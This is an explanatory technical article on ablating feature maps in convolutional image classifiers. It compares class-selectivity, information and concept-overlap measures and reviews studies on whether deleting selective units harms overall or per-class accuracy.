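# Deleting feature maps in convolutional networks: random versus class-relevant deletion, and what each shows about redundancy

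## Feature maps and how they are deleted

A convolutional neural network processes an image through layers of small learned filters. Each filter turns its input into a grid of numbers called a feature map, and a typical network computes thousands of these maps for every image. An image classifier computes a score for each category it was trained on, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom", and predicts the category with the highest score. To find out what a map contributes, researchers set all its values to zero in the trained network and measure how much accuracy falls.

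Deleting many randomly chosen maps from the last convolutional layers often does little harm to a network's accuracy. But in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) deleted the 20 maps that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

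### From image to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, with one slice for each input grid. In a convolution, the network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into one cell of a new grid. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation.

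The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The resulting grid is the feature map, and its high values mark where the image fits the filter's pattern. Each filter produces exactly one feature map (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*), so the number of filters equals the number of maps. Researchers also call a map a channel or a unit, though "unit" can mean a single neuron in other kinds of layer.

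All the filters that take the same input make up a layer, and the maps of one layer are the input to the next. A filter in the second layer combines all the maps of the first, so simple patterns such as edges can build up into patterns for snow or beds. The patch of image that affects a single cell also grows with each layer. Two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7.

Deeper layers also hold more maps. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a family of networks that includes VGG-16, which many deletion experiments use. Its first layers have 64 maps each. The number of maps doubles after most pooling steps, until it reaches 512. Each pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, which halves the height and width of every map. The 13 convolutional layers hold 4,224 maps in all,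 of which 3,072 are in the last six layers. One map is about 1.6% of an early layer but 0.2% of a late one, which affects any comparison of deletions between them.

The output stage converts the last layer's maps into class scores. In VGG-16 this takes three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer before. Many other networks use something simpler, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote out the arithmetic. The network first pools each map k into one number, F(k), by summing or averaging over all its positions. Each class c has a weight w(k, c) for each map, and the class score is the weighted sum

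S(c) = w(1, c)·F(1) + w(2, c)·F(2) + w(3, c)·F(3) + …

A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking exp(S(c)) for each class and dividing by the total over all classes. The class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Each map raises the scores of some classes, lowers the scores of others (where its weight is negative), and has little effect on the rest.

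### Deletion and pruning

To delete map k is to multiply it by zero for every image, while every weight in the network stays as training left it. Bau and colleagues did just this and did no retraining. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used the more general word ablation for clamping a map to any fixed value that no longer depends on the image; the map's own average is another candidate, but zero is the usual choice. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got there by another route and set the filter's weights and bias to zero. Every sum is then zero, and so is the map. (The two routes can part ways in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales and shifts the sums before the ReLU. Unless the experimenter removes the shift too, it can leave a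 constant behind.)

Deletion resembles pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. When Li and colleagues pruned a filter, they removed its map and the weights in the next layer that applied to that map. The arithmetic is the same as multiplying the map by zero, but pruning is usually followed by retraining. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, describe the standard cycle as train, prune, retrain, and say the network is retrained because pruning damages parameters it relied on. Retraining can be long, as in *PruneNAS* (2026), where the ImageNet networks were retrained for 300 epochs (passes over the training images).

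Retraining changes what the final accuracy measures. Li and colleagues cut the filters with the smallest weights, one layer at a time, from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The layers with 512 maps could each lose at least 60% of their filters with no effect on accuracy, or almost 90% with retraining. The network had been using the extra filters, but the remaining weights learned to do without them.

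In *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed a random half of the filters from each convolutional layer of a VGG-16, retraining as they went. Before pruning, the network classified 69% of test images correctly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The pruned network ended at 67% when they retrained on all the training images and at 57% when they used a tenth of them. They removed the same share of filters both times, so the ten-point gap comes from the retraining data, not from how much the lost maps had mattered. Mittal and colleagues therefore argued that a pruning study should report the damage before retraining separately from the recovery after it. Deletion experiments involve no retraining, so they measure only the damage.

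Pruned networks are usually retrained, but not always. *SPRUNN* (2026) describes an earlier method that prunes filters from the start and has no fine-tuning stage. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) removed 80% of the individual weights of an ImageNet network, which reduced its accuracy to under 4.1%, then restored accuracy to 78.9% without updating any trainable weight. They traced most of the damage to activations that varied less and less from layer to layer, until the last layers gave nearly the same output for every image. They removed individual weights rather than whole feature maps, but their result suggests that a large drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean the missing parts held irreplaceable information.

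### Three maps and two classes

A toy network shows what deletion does to a prediction. Suppose the last layer has three maps, which respond to snow, slopes and trees, and that there are two classes, with these weights:

S(ski resort) = 2·snow + 1·slopes + 0·trees

S(forest) = 0·snow + 0·slopes + 2·trees

Both of the following images show ski resorts. The numbers in the first row are the pooled values of the three maps.

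| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, slopes, trees | 3, 4, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Scores before deletion (ski resort, forest) | 10, 2 | 7, 4 |
| Scores after deleting the snow map | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Prediction after deletion | ski resort | forest |

The snow map contributed 6 points to "ski resort" in both images. Deleting it leaves the first prediction unchanged, because slopes alone outweigh the trees, but changes the second. In general, deleting map k reduces the lead of class A over class B by (w(k, A) − w(k, B))·F(k), and the prediction changes when this reduction is larger than the lead, which was 8 in the first image and 3 in the second. The effect on a prediction therefore depends as much on the other maps as on the deleted one.

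Deleting a feature map can make the network less confident without changing its answer. In the first image, the softmax probability of "ski resort" falls from 99.97% to 88%, but accuracy is unchanged because the classification is still correct. Deletions that are harmless on their own can also cause an error together. With only the slopes map deleted, "ski resort" still scores 6 against 2 in the first image. With both the snow and slopes maps deleted, it scores 0 against 2, and the network misclassifies the image.

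In a real network, deleting a map subtracts its share of a class score only when the map feeds directly into the weighted sum for that score. An earlier map feeds the next layer's filters, whose sums pass through more ReLUs. Deleting it therefore changes many later maps, and it has no fixed share of the class score.

### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is overall accuracy, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly. For ImageNet, researchers often report top-5 accuracy instead, which counts an image as correct if the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The overall accuracy drop is the fall in overall accuracy after a deletion.

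Class accuracy is the share of one class's images that the network classifies correctly, and the class accuracy drop is how far that share falls after a deletion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that if every class has equally many test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. This average can hide large drops in single classes. They deleted one map that responded to beds from AlexNet, an older and smaller network, which had been trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Some classes also gain a little from a deletion, which offsets losses elsewhere.

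Bau and colleagues used balanced two-way accuracy, which measures how well the network separates one class from all the others. Plain accuracy would be useless here, because a program that always answered "not a ski resort" would be right for 364 of every 365 images. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for the two sides, so that program would get 50%, the chance level, from 0% on ski resorts and 100% on everything else. The intact network's 81.4% for ski resorts therefore cannot be compared with its 53.3% for all scenes, where chance is 0.27%.

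A stricter test is whether the network still gives the same answers, right or wrong. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, measured the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a deletion. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a deletion spoils five of those and happens to correct five others. Accuracy is still 80%, but at most 90 labels are unchanged. Constant accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the network to be computing the same function as before. Their numbers are a limited guide to deleting whole maps, because their deletion tests counted every position in a map as a separate unit. A random deletion therefore removed scattered positions from many maps and seldom removed a complete one.

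A deletion curve plots accuracy against the number or share of maps deleted. It starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. Morcos and colleagues repeated the deletions in several random orders, because a single order might happen to delete an important map early, and summarized a curve by the area under it. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, a network that stays at 90% accuracy until half the maps are deleted and then declines steadily to 10% has an area of 0.70. A network that declines steadily from 90% to 10% by the halfway point and stays there has an area of 0.30. The area measures a network's overall robustness, but it doesn't show where accuracy drops, because different curves can have the same area.

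### What an unchanged accuracy could mean

If deleting a map leaves accuracy unchanged, the map may have been unused, for instance because the next layer gives it weights close to zero. Other maps may instead have compensated for its loss, as slopes did for snow in the first image. Or the network may have needed the map only for a single class or a few images, too few to noticeably change the average accuracy.

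Casper and colleagues distinguish between prunable and redundant units. A unit is prunable if removing it does not noticeably change the network's output, and redundant if a linear combination of other units in its layer reproduces its activity. Neither implies the other. An unused map can be prunable even if no other map resembles it. Conversely, two identical maps are both redundant, but they might have weights of 11 and −9 for some class. Together they add twice the map's value to the class score. Deleting the second leaves a contribution of eleven times that value, which could make the prediction wrong.

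Further deletions can help distinguish the explanations. Deleting a map with no outgoing weight is harmless whatever else is missing, but deleting a backed-up map does harm once its backups are gone. Deleting a map that serves one class affects only that class's accuracy.

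## Measuring how closely a feature map is tied to a class

Researchers have to identify which maps are tied to a class before they can delete them. They usually do this by running many labelled images through the intact network, recording each map's activity, and computing a score for how closely that activity follows a class. Several such scores are in use, and they often give conflicting results for the same map.

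### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues took their score from neuroscience, where similar indices describe how strongly a nerve cell prefers one stimulus. They averaged a map's activity over all its positions, and then over all the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean activity over all other classes, the class selectivity index is

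index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Activity is never negative after a ReLU, so the index runs from 0, for a map equally active for every class, to 1, for a map active for only one. A map that is never active would give 0/0. Morcos and colleagues scored such maps as 0, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a tiny constant to avoid the division by zero.

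Suppose a map has a mean activity of 2 for each of 100 classes and 0 for the other 900. Then μ_max is 2, and the mean over the other 999 classes is 99 × 2 / 999, or about 0.198. The index is 1.802 / 2.198, or about 0.82. A map can therefore score high while responding to many classes. A map that is equally active for m of C classes and inactive for the others scores (C − m) / (C + m − 2). With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a map that is active for two classes scores 0.80, nearly the same as the map above that is active for 100 of 1,000.

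*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports median selectivity indices of 0.90 and 0.91 for neurons in AlexNet's fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. A neuron equally active for 54 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and inactive for the rest would score 0.90. The paper's example of a "non-selective" neuron scored 0.71, which still means that its preferred class activated it about six times as strongly as the other classes did on average. Kanda and colleagues thought "relatively non-selective" might be a better name. They also averaged each neuron's activity over only five images per class, so the highest of the 1,000 averages is partly due to chance, which raises the index.

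The index does not depend on how active the map is. A map that averages 0.001 for one class and 0 for all others scores 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, the same as a map that averages 100 for that class and 0 for the others. Ignoring the scale of activity is partly reasonable, because multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing the map's outgoing weights by 1,000 would not change the network's output. But a map's contribution to the class score is its activity times its outgoing weight, and the index leaves out the weight too. If the first map has an outgoing weight of 2, it adds 0.002 points to the class score, so deleting it would have no noticeable effect. Morcos and colleagues compared the index with the sum of the absolute weights in each filter, a common pruning criterion, and found no correlation in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network.

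Class averages also hide the differences between images. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) shows this with made-up data for ten classes of 100 images each. A unit active for only one image scores 1, and so does a unit active for all 100 images of one class and no others. Another unit is strongly active for every image, but always slightly more so for one class. Its index is only 0.06, even though a threshold on its activation would pick out that class without error.

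### Correlation and information

Zhou and colleagues also computed the correlation between a map's activity x and the probability p(k) that the network assigns to class k:

corr(k) = E[(x − x̄)·(p(k) − p̄(k))] / (σ(x)·σ(p(k)))

Here E is the average over all images, the bars mark means, and σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means the class becomes less probable as the map becomes more active. This measure uses the network's predictions rather than the true labels, so if a map is active whenever the network misclassifies a youth hostel as a bedroom, those errors raise the map's correlation with "bedroom".

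Mutual information measures how much a map's activity T reveals about the true label Y:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

H(T) is the entropy of the activity, −Σ P(t)·log₂ P(t), which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. H(T | Y) is the entropy that remains once the label is known. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, computed it for neurons in fully connected networks, and for ReLU neurons they sorted the activity into just two bins, silent and active. They also proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which compares the distribution of activity within one class with the distribution over all images, and keeps the value for the most distinctive class:

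KL selectivity = max over classes y of Σ P(t | y)·log₂[P(t | y) / P(t)]

Mutual information is the average of the same sum over all classes, so the two differ only in taking the average or the maximum.

The following table applies all four measures to three hypothetical maps. Each map has the same activity for every image of the classes it responds to, and zero activity for all other images. There are 1,000 equally common classes, and the network always gives the correct class a probability of 100%.

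| | Active for 1 class | Active for 100 classes | Active for 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Highest correlation with a class's probability | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1 |
| KL selectivity (bits) | 9.97 | 3.32 | 1 |

The map that is active for 100 classes looks highly selective by the index but almost unrelated to any class by correlation. Mutual information ranks the three maps in the opposite order from the other measures, because a yes-or-no signal narrows down the label most, on average, when it splits the classes in half. Similarly, when Morcos and colleagues trained real networks on CIFAR-10, the maps had a lower selectivity index but higher mutual information with batch normalization than without it.

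All these measures score one map at a time, so they cannot detect what maps do together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on/off neurons in a two-class task. If an image belongs to the first class exactly when only one of the neurons is on, the pair determines the class, although each neuron alone may have zero mutual information with it. Two identical neurons get the same score, so both can score high even if the network needs only one of them. A layer whose maps all score high can therefore still be highly redundant.

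### Overlap with a visual concept

A late map may respond to something that many classes share, such as snow or wheels, rather than to a class. Network dissection, the method that Bau and colleagues used to label such maps, compares where in the image a map is active with where the thing is. For each map, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 1% of positions, counted over all images. A separate vision model marked the positions that show each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The score is the intersection over union:

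IoU = (share of positions above the threshold and showing the concept) / (share of positions above the threshold or showing the concept)

Each map gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues listed only maps that scored at least 4%. This threshold is low. If a concept also covers 1% of all positions, an IoU of 4% means that about 8% of the map's active positions show the concept, compared with 1% by chance. The match is real, but most of the map's active positions don't show the concept.

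The 512 maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 (conv5_3) included matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one map. A shared label doesn't establish that the extra maps are backups, because two "airplane" maps could respond to different views or parts of an airplane.

One of these maps had an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes, though "airplane" was not among the network's scene categories. Bau and colleagues then tested the map on ImageNet, where a threshold on its peak activity separated the two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. That accuracy still allows many other images to exceed the threshold. If the threshold is equally accurate for both groups, then in a set with one image from each of the 1,000 classes, about 1.7 of the 2 airplane images would exceed it,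 but so would about 144 of the other 998.

Where a map is active can also indicate how closely it is tied to a class, without any labelled concepts. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, connected a map's most active positions into a network, adding them in order of strength, and counted how many it took to form the first closed loop with a hole. If this number varied little between images of a class, they considered the map important to that class. Their score uses only images of that class, so a map could score well even if it responded just as consistently to images of other classes.

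### How far the measures disagree

Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The mean selectivity index was 0.49 in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 0.84 in fc6 and 0.85 in fc7. Of the 100 images that activated each unit most, an average of only 9.6% in conv5, 12.1% in fc6 and 15.4% in fc7 came from the same class. Their strictest continuous measure, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image of any other class does, averaged less than 0.25% in all three layers.

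The index was almost as high for a unit's second-highest-scoring class as for its highest, averaging 0.831 and 0.848 respectively in fc7. One neuron in that layer could not usefully be tied to a single class, since it scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans.

The strictest measure can understate how closely a unit is tied to a class. Even AlexNet's output neurons, each trained to represent one class, scored only about 5% on average before the softmax. The goldfinch neuron scored 8.4%, although nearly all goldfinch images activated it more than most other images did. A few images of other birds that activated it strongly would be enough to produce a score that low.

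Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined individual neurons more closely. Of the 2,239 fc7 neurons they sampled, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 strongest images from one class. One fc6 neuron looked like a monarch butterfly detector by both standards, with an index of 0.92 and 59 butterflies among its top 60 images. But 72 of the 1,241 butterfly images did not activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images that exceeded the threshold showed something else.

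That last figure partly reflects how rare the butterflies were. A neuron that responded to every butterfly and to 1% of the other images would still respond to almost six times as many other images as butterflies. No single neuron has to be a reliable detector, because the network combines evidence from thousands of them. So the result shows that this neuron isn't a butterfly detector, but it may still help the network recognize butterflies.

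Network dissection did no better in this comparison. The 2020 study looked at the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, one of them a VGG-16. Buses made up less than 75% of the images that activated these units most strongly in all three networks, which is below the level at which earlier work called a unit an object detector.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for obvious errors. They took units with a known matching concept and either removed half of the concept's labels at random or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including IoU and the correlation between activity and the concept's labels. The difference in mean activity, which is the numerator of the selectivity index, failed because it fell noticeably for only about 60%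 of units when half the labels were missing.

The selectivity index has the same weakness when a unit is seldom active. For example, a unit might respond equally to the five dogs and five cats in a set of 1,000 animal photos, and to nothing else. Its index is 1 for "pet" but still 0.99 for "dog", because the five cats hardly raise its average response to the 995 photos without dogs. Its IoU with the labels, calculated over whole photos rather than positions, is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "dog". The index therefore separates a class from a wider group least well when activity is rare, as it often is in late layers.

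### Selectivity rises with depth

Morcos and colleagues found that the selectivity index increased from early to late layers, both in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. Kanda and colleagues likewise found much lower values in AlexNet's first four convolutional layers than in its higher layers. Almost every photo contains edges, so a map that responds to edges has similar averages for all classes, unlike a map that responds to wheels.

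Network dissection results also suggest that feature maps are more closely tied to classes in deeper layers. In VGG-16, the number of object classes with a matching map rose from 28 to 51 between conv5_1 and conv5_3, while the number of parts fell slightly, from 25 to 22. Amjad and colleagues saw mutual information and KL selectivity increase with depth in networks trained on handwritten digits, though the trend was less clear on CIFAR-10. They advise against comparing such scores across layers, since an average score in a late layer could be exceptional in an early one.

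How much selectivity rises with depth depends on the measure. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, applied four measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. Only the measure built like the selectivity index rose clearly with depth. The share of maps counted as face-selective also varied widely, reaching 35% by one measure.

### Activity is not use

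All these scores come from observing an intact network, so they describe what makes a map active but not how later layers use its activity. The alternative is to delete each map in turn and rank the maps by the resulting damage, which is how Bau and colleagues chose their 20 ski-resort maps. Maps that rank highly by either method can be called "class-relevant", but the two rankings need not agree. In Lado and Dobs's network, the measure that best matched the deletion ranking had an absolute correlation with it of only 0.29.

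## Deleting one feature map at a time

Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time from three trained networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. A unit's class selectivity index barely predicted how much damage deleting it did. If the index measured how much a network uses a map, deleting a highly selective map should have done more damage than deleting an unselective one. Researchers have since disagreed about what this result means.

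### Selectivity and the average loss

Morcos and colleagues measured damage by the rise in test loss. The usual loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, and the test loss is the average over all test images. If p falls from 90% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 even though the prediction is still correct, so measuring loss can detect effects that measuring accuracy would miss.

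They then ranked the units by selectivity and by damage, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.095 in the MNIST network, where many highly selective units had almost no effect when deleted. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective maps tended to do less damage. Selective maps were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage overall, though it seemed somewhat related to damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

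The correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage comes from combining the data from all the layers, which can create a negative correlation by itself. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in the later layers.

They nevertheless suggested that highly selective units "may actually be harmful to network performance", partly because batch normalization, which usually improves networks, had made the maps less selective. They also warned that studying a network through its most selective units might mislead researchers. They measured only class selectivity, and left open whether the same was true of units that respond to features such as wheels. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, told general readers more simply that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons whose responses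 look confusing.

The correlations don't show that selective maps are "harmful". If a map harms the network, deleting it should reduce the loss. A negative correlation means only that deleting selective maps does less damage than deleting others, which could be true even if every deletion increased the loss. The evidence from batch normalization is indirect, because batch normalization changes much about training besides selectivity.

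### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied within months by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class. They deleted single maps from AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, using versions trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The bed map described earlier was in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places. Deleting it reduced accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Deleting a map in the same network that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy by 50 points on the waterfall class, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, deleting a map that responded to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

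For more than half of the conv5 maps in the Places network, deleting just that map lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower it by only 0.063 and 0.041 points. Deleting the bed map lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Allowing for rounding, that is a drop of between 0.1 and 0.3 points, or between 37 and 110 points summed over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points, which could be nearly all of the net loss or only about a third of it.

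The following table compares three hypothetical maps in a network with 365 classes.

| Effect of deleting the map | Largest class drop (points) | Overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One class loses 23 points, the others are unchanged | 23 | 0.06 |
| One class loses 23 points, each of the others gains 0.1 | 23 | −0.04 (a gain) |
| Every class loses 1 point | 1 | 1 |

A selective map is likely to resemble one of the first two, because it is mainly active for a few classes. A map that responds to edges in every photo is more like the third. The selective maps rank first by largest single-class drop and last by overall drop. Selectivity can therefore predict damage to the worst-hit class even when it is unrelated, or even negatively related, to overall damage.

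Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the Places network. Their plots count a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so the positive correlation between selectivity and "overall accuracy drop" means that deleting more selective maps did less damage overall. The negative correlation with "max class accuracy drop" means that deleting them did more damage to the worst-hit class. Of the measures they tried, only the sum of a filter's absolute weights correlated with greater damage both overall and to the worst-hit class.

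A map's selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy that deleting it caused for any one class better than its match with a visual concept did. Zhou and colleagues thought that maps matching a concept spread their contribution over many classes, as a bed map might help with bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms. Bau and colleagues later found support for this in VGG-16. For each scene class, they listed the four maps whose individual deletion reduced accuracy most. Maps on many of these lists matched concepts better than maps on one or none.

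Averaging over classes explains less when there are few of them. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a 23-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. The test loss is also an average over images, so an effect on one class is again diluted only tenfold. Selectivity was a poor predictor in the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks too, so averaging over hundreds of classes cannot be the whole explanation.

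When there are few classes, a better explanation is that deleting a specialized unit harms fewer of them. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) deleted single units from an MNIST network with an accuracy of 94.6% and only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Deleting one of these units mainly affected the digit 1 and reduced overall accuracy by 11.6 points, roughly what the network would lose if it misread every 1. Deleting another reduced accuracy by more than 80 points on each of four digits and by 44.5 points overall. The specialized unit mattered, but deleting it reduced overall accuracy far less than deleting the general one. Single deletions do much more damage in so small a network than in one with hundreds of maps per layer, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but not its usual size.

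Two of the original researchers later used the per-class measure in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). They reported a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, where the minus sign again means that deleting more selective units did more damage. They called the correlation significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so knowing that a map is highly selective isn't enough to tell whether deleting it will noticeably hurt any class. By then the two sides agreed on the direction of the effect and differed mainly on how much it matters.

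The selectivity index also doesn't reliably identify which class will lose accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, deleting a unit did not always damage the class it was selective for. This is unsurprising, because a correct prediction changes only if the deletion removes more than the correct class's lead over the other classes. A map that detects beds could be more active for bedrooms than for hostels, yet deleting it could reduce accuracy more on hostels if the network recognizes them by a smaller margin.

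### How much of the largest drop is chance

When a map is deleted, the largest accuracy drop among hundreds of classes is partly noise. The deletion causes some images to be newly misclassified and others to be newly classified correctly, and these changes are spread unevenly across classes by chance. Some class will therefore lose several points of accuracy even if the map isn't specific to any class.

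The size of this effect depends on how many test images each class has, and the published numbers for Places conflict. Zhou and colleagues give 200 images per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet. *Places* (2016), which introduced the 365-class dataset, gives 50 validation images per class, while Bau and colleagues give 100. The reported drops of 23 and 15 points rule out 50, because each image would change accuracy by 2 points and every drop would be an even number.

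The following table shows how large the largest drop in class accuracy would be on average by chance alone, rounded to the nearest half point. It assumes that there are 365 classes and that the deletion corrects as many image classifications as it spoils and affects all classes equally.

| Share of images that change | 50 images per class | 100 images per class | 200 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
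| 2% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 10 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be chance. Chance is a more serious concern for the claim that, for over half of the maps, deletion lowers some class's accuracy by more than 10 points. With 100 images per class, fewer than one map in 200 would produce such a drop by chance if deletion changed the results for 5% of the images, but nearly one in five would if it changed 10%. It is unclear from the small overall drops which percentage is closer to the truth, because newly correct classifications offset new errors. Even one in five is well short of half, however, and with 200 images per class hardly any map would produce such a drop by chance. On ImageNet, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the largest chance drops would be bigger.

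Several of Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that most of the large drops are real. If the drops were due to chance, the gains would be about as large, but Zhou and colleagues described the gains as slight. The classes that lost most were related to what the map responded to, unlike the classes that gained. Deleting random directions, which mix many maps, produced smaller class drops on the same images.

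They also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class, using the conv5 maps of three AlexNets, and tested it on the maps of two others that had started from different random weights. It was right for 38.08% of the maps when given each map's selectivity for every class, 38.28% when given correlations with the class probabilities, and 38.67% when given matches with visual concepts. A random guess would be right 0.27% of the time, and the classifier could not beat that if chance decided which class was hit worst. Always naming the class that is most often hit worst would be a fairer baseline, but it would match these scores only if one class were the worst hit for more than a third of all maps.

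The three measures' scores are too close to show that one is better, although Zhou and colleagues wrote that concept matches outperformed the other two. Conv5 has 256 maps in each of the two test networks, and the scores correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions out of 512.

Each drop is still likely to be an overestimate, because choosing the largest favours classes in which chance added to the real damage. Jordan (2023) found a related effect in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. When whole networks were trained repeatedly, their accuracy differed substantially on a fixed test set but very little on the wider population of images from which it came. A difference of a few points on one sample of images may therefore largely disappear on another.

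Researchers can avoid the overestimate by choosing the class or the maps on one set of images and measuring the damage on another. Bau and colleagues, for example, ranked maps by the damage on training images and then tested the deletions on validation images.

Noise may also weaken the measured correlation between selectivity and class damage. Deleting a map that is active for most images probably changes more predictions, so chance adds more to its largest class drop. This inflates the measured damage for unselective maps, and the true correlation could therefore be stronger than 0.22.

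Overall accuracy is also a noisy measure, since most single deletions barely change it. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests a more extreme case by setting single weights to zero. The resulting changes in accuracy were close to noise level for large networks, so the ranking of weights by damage was most reliable for LeNet, a much smaller network.

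### Selective neurons in fully connected layers

Kanda and colleagues studied the effect of deletion on average loss, mainly in fully connected layers. They deleted each of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 and in fc7, one at a time, in both AlexNet and VGG-19 (a deeper relative of VGG-16), and recorded the percentage change in loss. A typical deletion had a tiny effect. In AlexNet, the median change was an increase of 0.053% in fc6 and 0.064% in fc7.

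Deleting the more selective neurons again did less damage. The correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was −0.43 in AlexNet's fc6 and −0.32 in VGG-19's, but only −0.09 and −0.10 in fc7. Each figure comes from a single layer, so combining data across layers cannot explain these correlations. Most convolutional layers also had negative correlations, but the last one in each network did not, which agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found in late layers. The clearest evidence against the importance of selective units comes from fc6 and doesn't extend to the late feature maps that Zhou and colleagues studied.

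For a neuron to be "harmful", deleting it must reduce the loss. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, this was true of 597 of the roughly 2,048 neurons with above-median selectivity (29%), and the improvement was slight.

Kanda and colleagues found that deleting one of these 597 neurons typically increased the loss for the neuron's preferred category (median change 0.000196) and reduced it for the other categories (median change −0.000138). They concluded that selective neurons improve the network's performance on their preferred category but worsen it on the others.

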